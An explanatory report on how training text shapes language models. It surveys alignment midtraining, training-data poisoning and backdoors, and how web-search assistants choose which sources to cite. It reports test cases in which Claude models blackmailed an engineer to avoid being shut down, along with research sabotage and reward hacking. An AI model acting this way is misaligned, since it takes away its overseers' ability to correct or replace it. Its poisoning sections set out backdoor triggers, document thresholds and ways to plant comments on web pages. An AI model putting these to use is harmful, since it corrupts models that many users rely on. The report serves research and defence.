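Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion using its own documents. In a 2025 test, Claude models acting as an email agent learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. They sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

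They then trained models on stories about admirable AI characters and invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used these methods, among others, for every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

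The stories did better here than in Tice's study, possibly because they narrated a character's reasons and feelings in detail, whereas the AI in Tice's fiction was often a minor character. The models were also more capable. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes a story effective.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) covered this work as an explanation of the blackmail. The experiments show that good stories help, but they don't show that bad stories caused the problem. Nobody has tested that by training a Claude model without science fiction. A remedy that used no stories also worked well. After training on 3 million tokens of chats in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1 percent of such tests, down from 22 percent.

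Documents may be most useful for showing a model what to learn from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability explanation came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

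Li and colleagues used the same method to teach two larger models how to respond to being replaced. The documents, combined with fine-tuning on example conversations, lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered it nearly as much. But with enough fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), which adapts the method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also attributes the traits' robustness to the example conversations.

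In those experiments, the conversations agreed with the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they disagree. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One model was trained first on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that put profit above the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent.

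Yet in conversation this model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Knowing the charter and claiming to favour it did not determine the model's choices. The result held for models of up to about 110 billion parameters, so size is an unlikely explanation. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues warn that leading companies may use better methods. Still, commercial models are post-trained on examples from many sources, and some of these very likely conflict with the developer's documents.

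The same study found that documents were a weak substitute for practice examples. When the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, training on documents about the other two raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19 to 53 percent. In another model, compliance rose only from 26 to 37 percent.

Text that expresses an assistant's values may affect a model more deeply if it is included from the start of training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the text so far against a constitution's values. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. A model trained on them only in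 midtraining did not, although it resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers at least as well.

This seems to contradict Tice's finding that text added late in training is enough. The difference may come from the tests, since Tice's documents closely resembled its test scenarios, while Minder's dilemmas were new to the model. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and about 19 in the 3-billion-parameter one, but both models are tiny by commercial standards. The advantage also shrank when the style of post-training did not match that of the comments.

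When a model learns one narrow bad habit, such as cheating on programming tasks, it can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues could not prevent this with their aligned documents, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that synthetic documents do not protect a model from it when the bad habit is reward hacking. Developers can instead try to improve behaviour in post-training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

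*Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) speculates that a capable model might come to distrust its developers if it realized they had fabricated flattering documents about AI. No experiment supports this yet. Stories that are plainly fiction, like those Anthropic used, may carry less of this risk because they are not presented as fact.

### Writing for future models

If text about AI affects the models trained on it, people might want to change what they publish. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Hu's results to argue that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. Others would rather add useful text to the training data. Gavin Leech, quoted in *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, suggests treating models as if they had stable preferences and getting that idea into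 the data.

The main difficulty is that a single essay is a tiny share of the training text. An essay of 1,000 words comes to about 1,300 tokens, while Dolma 3 contains about 5.9 trillion. Even if the essay passed every filter and appeared seven times, it would make up less than two billionths of the corpus. Reaching 1 percent, the share that synthetic documents had in Tice's corpus, would take more than six million such essays, each repeated seven times.

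It may be fairer to compare an essay with other text on the same subject, since a source has more influence when there is little else on that subject. But the blocklist in Tice's study flagged about 46 billion tokens as being about AI, and one essay would be about one part in 36 million of that. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation, calling anything the project's staff write "a drop in the ocean".

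The AI Futures Project has an interest in the question because it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems turn against people. Tice and colleagues based one of their test scenarios, in which a model designs its successor, on a passage from *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. As evidence, it points out that Claude reflects its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most text on the internet does not. The blackmail results weaken this argument somewhat, since Kutasov and colleagues concluded that pretraining still affects behaviour in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

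Developers can give a text far more weight than its author can. The first set of stories Anthropic tested had only 14 million tokens, about as many as 11,000 essays, but the model was trained on them in a separate stage shortly before post-training, so they weren't scattered among trillions of other tokens. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The developer's choice matters for outside writers too. The group Hyperstition assembled hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and some of them reached a model because Tice and colleagues included them in their midtraining experiments. Writers who want to influence models would therefore do better to persuade a developer to use their work than to publish it and wait for a crawler to collect it.

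The same method can promote more specific causes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses synthetic documents to try to give models compassion for animals. Whoever chooses the text for a late stage of training can promote such a value with far fewer words than a campaign on the open web would need.

Researchers and the public need to discuss what could go wrong with AI in order to prevent it. Keeping quiet would clearly hinder that, and its benefit is uncertain. Both the size and the direction of the effect are unclear, since misaligned documents spread throughout Tice's training left the finished model better than the baseline, and in OpenAI's chat tests they often helped as much as aligned ones. Turner, whose essay named the hypothesis, still calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. If the effect does turn out to be serious,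 developers can remove the text or outweigh it with better examples, without asking anyone to stop writing.

Text about a particular model may be an exception to some of this. One expert told the AI Futures Project that descriptions of a named model's misbehaviour are more concerning than stories about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the name. There is also much less text about any one model than about AI as a whole, so each article makes up a larger share of the text about that model. Hu's documents discussed Claude by name, but they totalled more than 90 million tokens for each version, far more than a few critical articles would supply.

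## Planting text in training data

Anthropic and Tice's group could add the stories and documents they wrote to the training data because they controlled the training. An outsider who wants to influence a model has to put text on the web that the crawler collects and the filters keep. Several groups have studied whether this kind of poisoning could work, mostly by training small models on text they planted themselves.

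Someone who plants text in training data may want to create either a backdoor or an opinion shift. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, is in the prompt. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it, because prompts without the trigger get normal answers. An *opinion shift* needs no trigger and, if it works, slightly changes the answer for everyone who asks about the subject. A carmaker that wants its cars recommended, or a government that wants its leaders described more kindly, would need an opinion shift. The most alarming figures about poisoning come from experiments on backdoors.

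### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A model that learns this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

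The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant text without adding any work.

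The same pattern appeared with other backdoors. When the researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended on how many planted examples the model had processed and hardly at all on their share of the text. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success.

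The pretraining experiments did not include post-training, so an assistant built on these models might no longer have the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested whether backdoors survive post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted text in 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus and then post-trained the models. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived, as did one that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The gibberish backdoor also survived when they planted text in only 0.001 percent of the corpus. A backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not survive. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but their answers were no more harmful than those of unpoisoned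 models.

### Why that number does not apply to opinions

A trigger is a string that appears almost nowhere else. The rest of the corpus contains no evidence about what should follow it, so adding more clean text does little to counteract the planted documents. A claim about free childcare has to compete with everything else in the corpus about childcare. As a very rough model, suppose the probability of the planted answer equals its share of the relevant text:

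$$P(\text{planted answer})=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of planted documents and $m$ is the number of other documents that support a different answer. For a trigger, $m$ is close to zero, so 250 documents can be enough in a corpus of any size. If 50,000 documents support a different opinion, 250 planted documents give the planted opinion a probability of 0.5 percent, and doubling the corpus roughly halves that probability.

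Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this kind of competition in the case of facts. They further trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France. Some statements gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille.

| False statements as a share of the training text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
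| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55% |

The training set contained only these statements, so the percentages are shares of everything said on the subject in that stage of training. A campaign would find it very hard to supply even 10 percent of the text on a well-covered subject. A model's preference typically stayed the same for a long stretch and then flipped quickly. When every statement was false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens.

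When true and false statements were equally common, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time. This is presumably partly because they had learned the true answers in pretraining, but true answers may also be easier to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models tended to prefer the correct solution, though this preference could weaken when the errors followed a pattern they could learn. Opinions have no correct answer in this sense, so models may lack the same protection against planted opinions.

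The apparent quality of the source seems to matter little. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on invented documents supporting false facts, stating the claim directly and consistently across documents had a large effect, while realism and credible-looking institutions had a much smaller one. A coordinated campaign should therefore have more influence per page than people who each make a different argument. Waight and colleagues expect this of state media that repeat the same wording.

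### From expired domains to comment sections

Planted text can affect a model only if it reaches a training corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses that attackers could have used at the time. The first affected collections of captioned images, which developers often publish as lists of web addresses. By the time someone downloads the images for training, some of the domains have expired and may have new owners. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large collections. The researchers found no sign that anyone had done so.

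Six of the ten collections in the study now come with a hash for each image, so users can reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless files, because websites often resize or compress their images. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original. Text corpora made from Common Crawl are less affected by this problem because the archive stores the text itself.

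The second weakness concerned Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found the timing of the snapshots predictable enough that an attacker might get changes into 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent. These estimates leave out the blocks and rate limits that would stop many of the edits. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until editors had checked recent changes. They notified Wikipedia but did not report that it had adopted either fix.

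Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1 percent of a training corpus, relying on the estimate that an attack could affect 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. At the time, Wikipedia supplied 4.3 percent of the training data for the OLMo models, so such an attack would have affected almost 0.3 percent of the data. Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04 percent of the newer Dolma 3 corpus, so the same attack would now affect less than 0.003 percent of it.

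An attacker who wants to reach more of the corpus has to use ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where visitors can add text to a site they do not own. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with short planted ones, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters.

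| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language check | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5 percent, so the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

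or about 0.13 percent. To get 250 planted pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000 pages. This is less work than it sounds, because most of those pages have no comment section. Only about 6,500 of them would receive a comment, and Graf and colleagues consider that well within reach of automated posting.

In other ways, the estimate makes the attack look easier than it is. By the researchers' count, only about 23 percent of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try more than 800,000 of them. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, and the crawler has to visit the page after the comment appears. The figure of 250 comes from Souly's backdoor documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf's planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250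 short comments on otherwise ordinary pages would create a backdoor.

The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Planted comments survived almost as often as the original ones, and a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every step. When GPT-4.1 revised its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, their survival did not improve significantly.

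Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but this does not get the text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because advertisements load through JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run it. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate embedded frames whose text is not part of the page. A few slots had text in the page itself, but it was either Google's automatic suggestions or stray code.

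### What the planted text does to a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with planted comparisons of two companies, such as Citroen and Renault. The planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model favoured the planted company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

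| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Some of the remaining differences may be noise, because they are small and the test used only 20 questions per pair of companies.

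The planted text in those runs was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which is easy to filter out. Plain prose without speaker labels, which is more like real comments, affected the base models almost as much. But after post-training, the two largest models given plain prose were within 0.3 points of the unpoisoned ones.

At the lowest rate, the effect on the base models grew with their size. A larger model trains on more text, so the same percentage means more planted tokens. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 planted tokens at the 0.001 percent rate and shifted by 11.1 points. The smallest model trained on about 260,000 at the 0.01 percent rate and shifted by 9.5. Before post-training, the amount of planted text therefore seems to matter more than its share for brand preferences, much as it does for backdoors. This is probably because few web pages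 compare Citroen directly with Renault, so the planted text had little competition. The same amount of text about free childcare would probably have a smaller effect.

Zhang and colleagues found more lasting effects. Their fourth attack had no trigger and promoted one side in each of 100 comparisons, half between products and half on factual questions, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. On the factual questions, it always promoted the wrong answer. Even after post-training, models of up to 7 billion parameters favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did. It is unclear why the effect persisted in Zhang's models and mostly faded in Graf's larger ones. The two groups used different post-training data, and both used far less post-training than a commercial developer would. Zhang's models had completed only 5 percent of a normal pretraining run.

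*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) came closer than the brand comparison to testing opinions on a public controversy. It used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model further on text in which 100 passages from the posts made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. They repeated the training with corrected versions of the posts and with neutral text.

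The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After it was trained on the false posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave figures such as 13 or 133. In a follow-up experiment, the training passages described "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, and 58 percent of the model's answers still included the claim of arson arrests. The model evidently learned the misleading account more easily than the exact figure.

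### Defences and their limits

Developers could start by recording where each part of a page came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, then removing them or filtering them more strictly. Developers could also compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. None of these measures has been tested, and removing comments would also remove what ordinary readers wrote about childcare, so publishers' text would make up even more of the corpus. Site owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting automated posts. About 85 percent of the pages with comments use the publishing software WordPress, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

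Knowing the source of a text is less useful when a campaign runs its own websites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, or when official wording has already spread to unrelated sites. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This rule would stop a lone vandal, but it could help a campaign large enough to repeat its claims on many sites.

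Auditors can search a corpus for a known false claim, but not for a trigger that only the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues expect automated filters to catch some gibberish and some harmful dialogues but miss most fluent comparisons of products. Strict filtering also removes a lot of good text. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a filter that removed 6.3 percent of the training data and still left half of the poisoned examples. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3, 6.3 percent would be about 370 billion tokens.

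Checking each dataset separately can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples. These examples had little or no effect alone, but they created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples that didn't contain the trigger.

Testing the finished model can also reveal the effects of planted text, but general benchmarks are a poor test. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The researchers then checked the model's answers against a database of medical knowledge, which caught 92 percent of the harmful ones. About a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.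 This kind of check wouldn't work for questions of value, such as whether childcare should be free, because no database could settle them.

Direct questions can also give a misleading measure of how a planted claim affects a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, and the models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. The models then answered yes-or-no questions in a game where a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cities as the capital. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the true capitals. In other runs with less false text, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led the rule to pick the false one.

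Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data and check which still work at the end of training. This would provide evidence about models at commercial scale, where outsiders cannot run such experiments.

Rewriting the training text with a language model works well against some kinds of poisoning. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages with planted text, only about 1 percent of the gibberish survived. The trigger for harmful answers survived in 7 percent of pages, although the harmful content survived in 70 percent. Rewriting protects much less against attempts to shift a model's opinions, since about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

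If planted text does get through, a developer can try to correct the model with further training, but adding more clean text may not be enough. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the model gave the false capitals more often after further training on text that did not mention the countries concerned. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, with models preferring the right city at least 96 percent of the time. But after this correction, models whose original training had replaced the true statements with false ones were only 10.8 percent accurate in the game, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had received the same correction without the earlier false training scored 88.4 percent.

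The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web; accuracy after correction was then 82.7 percent. These experiments used a single model, and correcting some other models caused errors even when they had not been poisoned. A developer who corrects a planted claim therefore needs to test both whether the model can state the fact and how it uses it.

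## How an assistant with web search chooses its sources

In a web search, a page such as the parents' association's can drop out when the assistant writes its queries, when the search engine ranks pages, or when the model decides which ones to open and cite.

*What Drives AI Citations?*, by Mahe Chen and Nick Koudas of the University of Toronto, follows pages through the whole sequence. Every day for 90 days in the summer of 2026, their software sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. It also sent 55 questions about software that helps building and engineering firms write proposals. The 158,099 answers show only which pages each assistant cited, so the researchers sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again, repeating the home internet questions 13 times, and recorded the assistants' search queries too. For ChatGPT, they also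 obtained the ranked list of pages that its search returned.

### From one question to several searches

ChatGPT turned each question into about four short, keyword-style queries, keeping 43 percent of the question's words. It added the current year to 23 percent of the queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28 percent. Gemini wrote about three queries per question, stayed closer to the original wording, and rarely added a brand.

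When ChatGPT received the same question twice in one day, only 2.7 percent of the distinct search queries it wrote and 15 percent of the distinct pages it cited appeared both times. Checking one answer therefore reveals little about how often an assistant cites a page.

Sometimes the assistant does not search. The marketing agency Grow and Convert typed 100 questions from would-be buyers into ChatGPT's website, and it answered 17 of them without searching. In those cases, a page can affect the answer only if the model learned from it in training.

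### Which pages the search returns

ChatGPT cited about 3 pages per question, drawn from the 26 that its search returned. In the repeated runs on home internet, all 22,315 cited addresses came from the search results. Grow and Convert had suggested that ChatGPT recalls some addresses from training, because it sometimes gave a page's old title. The Toronto data do not support this, and an out-of-date search index could also produce old titles. But the Toronto researchers used the API, the interface for programmers, and the website may work differently.

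ChatGPT's search seems to rank pages more by meaning than by shared words. A page's rank had a correlation of 0.20 with a measure of similarity in meaning and 0.08 with a standard measure of keyword matching. Both correlations are low, so the ranking must depend largely on signals that outsiders cannot see.

ChatGPT cites high-ranking search results much more often than low-ranking ones. Its citation rate fell from 43.8 percent at the first rank to 12.2 percent at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5 percent at ranks 11 to 20. *The Fan-Out Effect*, a report by AirOps, which sells software to marketers, found a similar decline on ChatGPT's website, from 58.4 percent for the first result to 14.2 percent for the tenth.

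Part of the advantage comes simply from being first in the list. *What Drives AI Citations?* tested this by giving models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotating the order so that every source appeared in every position. The model behind ChatGPT cited a source 60 percent of the time when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. The model behind Gemini cited a source 57 to 59 percent of the time, wherever the source appeared.

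Given the same sources, different models use them in similar ways. In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) gave up to ten models five sources for each of 229 questions and measured how much of the answer relied on each source. On average, a model's ranking of the sources had a correlation of 0.70 with the combined ranking of the other models. So if assistants from different companies cite very different pages in practice, the main reason may be that their searches return different pages.

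### From 26 pages to 3

At the same rank, the odds of a citation (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.7 times as high for the internet providers' own pages, and also higher for shorter pages. Comparison pages and Reddit threads had about a third of the odds of other pages at the same rank.

When an assistant finds a page but does not cite it, the page usually does not answer the question. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pairs of pages found for the same question, one cited and one not. A language model labeled the problem with each uncited page, and its labels agreed with human ones in 84 percent of a sample of 100. In 65.5 percent of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the relevant information, as a page about British tax dates would for a question about American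 deadlines. In another 23.6 percent, it had technical faults, such as text that the software could not extract. Poor presentation was the problem in only 5.4 percent.

ChatGPT may never open many of the pages its search returns. Linehan (2026) reports in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, an analysis for the marketing software company Ahrefs, that ChatGPT first receives a title, an address and sometimes a short extract for each page, and uses these to decide which pages to open. It also receives Reddit threads through what seems to be a separate feed. It cited 1.93 percent of those threads, compared with 88 percent of the pages from general search.

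Linehan concludes that ChatGPT learns from Reddit without citing it. The data do not establish this, because they do not show which threads ChatGPT read. A better test would remove the threads from the search results and check whether the answers change. If Linehan is right, counting citations underestimates the influence of user-generated content (pages anyone can write on, such as forum threads).

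The share of retrieved links that ChatGPT cites depends heavily on what a study counts as retrieved. It was about half in the Ahrefs study but only 12 percent in the Toronto study.

### Why popular advice seems to work

Marketers often advise site owners to add a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author's name, or structured data (code that labels a page's contents for machines). Zyppy's *AI Citation Ranking Factors Analysis*, a review of 54 studies, patents and other sources, reports that nearly every study of structured data finds more citations for pages that have it.

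These studies mostly compare pages from different sites, and popular sites are more likely to have such features. Suppose a popular site has 80 pages with an FAQ block and 20 without, and assistants cite each page 10 times. An obscure site has 20 pages with the block and 80 without, and assistants cite each page twice. Pages with the block then average 8.4 citations and pages without it average 3.6, even though the block makes no difference on either site.

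*What Drives AI Citations?* avoids this problem by comparing pages only with others on the same site. In simplified form, its model is

$$y_{pw}=\alpha_w+\beta x_{pw}+\varepsilon_{pw}$$

where $y_{pw}$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of citations for page $p$ on website $w$, $x_{pw}$ is a feature of the page, and $\varepsilon_{pw}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Each website has its own baseline, $\alpha_w$, so the estimate of $\beta$ depends only on differences between pages of the same site. The table shows how many more or fewer citations went with each feature.

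| Feature | Comparing all pages | Comparing pages of the same site |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author's name | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (per standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. However, if a site adds structured data to every page at once, any benefit becomes part of the site's baseline, and the comparison can't detect it.

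Pages whose text closely matched the questions were cited more often. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5 percent more citations than other pages on the same site. The parents' association would probably be cited more for a paragraph that directly answers "Should childcare be free?" than for a list of its demands. A matching title was associated with 16.8 percent more citations from Gemini but made no difference with ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT rewrites the question more freely.

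Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. How often a page appeared in ChatGPT's search results, and how often it was near the top, explained 32 percent. This is partly to be expected, since ChatGPT can cite only what its search returns, and it doesn't explain why the search returns some pages more often or ranks them higher. For the business software questions, the corresponding figures were 10 and 30 percent, but with so few pages the difference could be due to chance.

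Frequently cited pages did not stay that way for long either. ChatGPT's citations in two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14 percent of their variation. Sites with high harmonic centrality, the score that guides Common Crawl's crawler, received more citations overall, but only because assistants cited more of their pages.

### Does a high Google rank help?

Marketing studies report that a page at the top of Google has nearly an even chance of a citation, whereas the Toronto researchers found that ChatGPT's search hardly ever returns the pages that Google does. The highest estimate, 46 to 48 percent, comes from preliminary figures by the marketer Brie Moreau, which Burns reported on Common Crawl's blog. A similar one comes from AirOps' *The Influence of Retrieval, Fan-out, and Google SERPs on ChatGPT Citations*, which covers 15,000 questions. The studies measured different things:

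| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moreau, in Burns | Chance that AI cites a site ranked first by Google | 46–48% |
| AirOps | Share cited, among retrieved pages that Google ranks first | 43.2% |
| AirOps | Share of cited pages in Google's top 20 | 55.8% |
| Grow and Convert | Share of cited pages in Google's first ten pages of results | 27% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | Share of retrieved pages in Google's top 50 | 3% |

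The second and last rows are consistent. Suppose ChatGPT's search returns 1,000 pages, of which 30 are in Google's top 50 and 10 of those rank first. If ChatGPT cites four of the ten, pages ranked first have a 40 percent chance of being cited, even though 97 percent of the retrieved pages are outside Google's top 50. AirOps studied only pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved, so the chance that any given page ranked first on Google will be cited must be lower than AirOps's 43.2 percent, unless ChatGPT retrieves every such page.

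The third and last rows conflict. If 3 percent of the 26 retrieved pages are in Google's top 50, each answer draws on about 0.8 such pages. Even if ChatGPT always cited those pages, they would make up about a quarter of its three citations, well below 55.8 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different systems. The Toronto researchers used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, through the API. Grow and Convert used the website and got a figure between the two extremes. Its questions were also commercial, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole gap. ChatGPT's search may also have changed between the studies. The time and place of the Google searches are a less likely cause, because the Toronto researchers ran theirs within two days and with a US location.

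The studies' results are much closer for sites than for pages. Grow and Convert found that about 50 percent of cited pages belonged to a site that appeared somewhere in Google's results. In the Toronto data, 51 percent of retrieved pages belonged to a site in Google's top 50. A site that does well on Google therefore has a reasonable chance of doing well in ChatGPT, often with a different page. The Google rank itself may not be the cause, since both systems may favour the same sites for similar reasons.

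Google's own assistants also cite many pages from outside its top search results. Gemini uses Google Search, but 93 percent of the pages it cited were outside the top 50. Zyppy reports an Ahrefs finding that 38 percent of citations in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, came from the top ten.

### When the model already knows a name

Training can also affect what an assistant finds through search. The Toronto researchers asked the models, without letting them search, which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its search queries for that question 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for other brands.

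A search that contains a brand's name is likely to return pages about that brand. Websites in the prior also ranked higher in ChatGPT's results, and at equal rank they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. They supplied 47 percent of ChatGPT's citations. Websites in the prior for a different question supplied 25 percent, so much of the preference was specific to the question.

In 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand. *What Drives AI Citations?* attributes such mentions to the model's memory, which is plausible, but some of the names could have come from pages that ChatGPT retrieved and did not cite. An older test also suggests that brand mentions come from memory. According to Stan Ventures' *Google vs. ChatGPT Overlap*, brands on Google's first page appeared in about 62 percent of GPT-5's answers to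 1,000 queries, and letting the model search the web hardly changed that figure.

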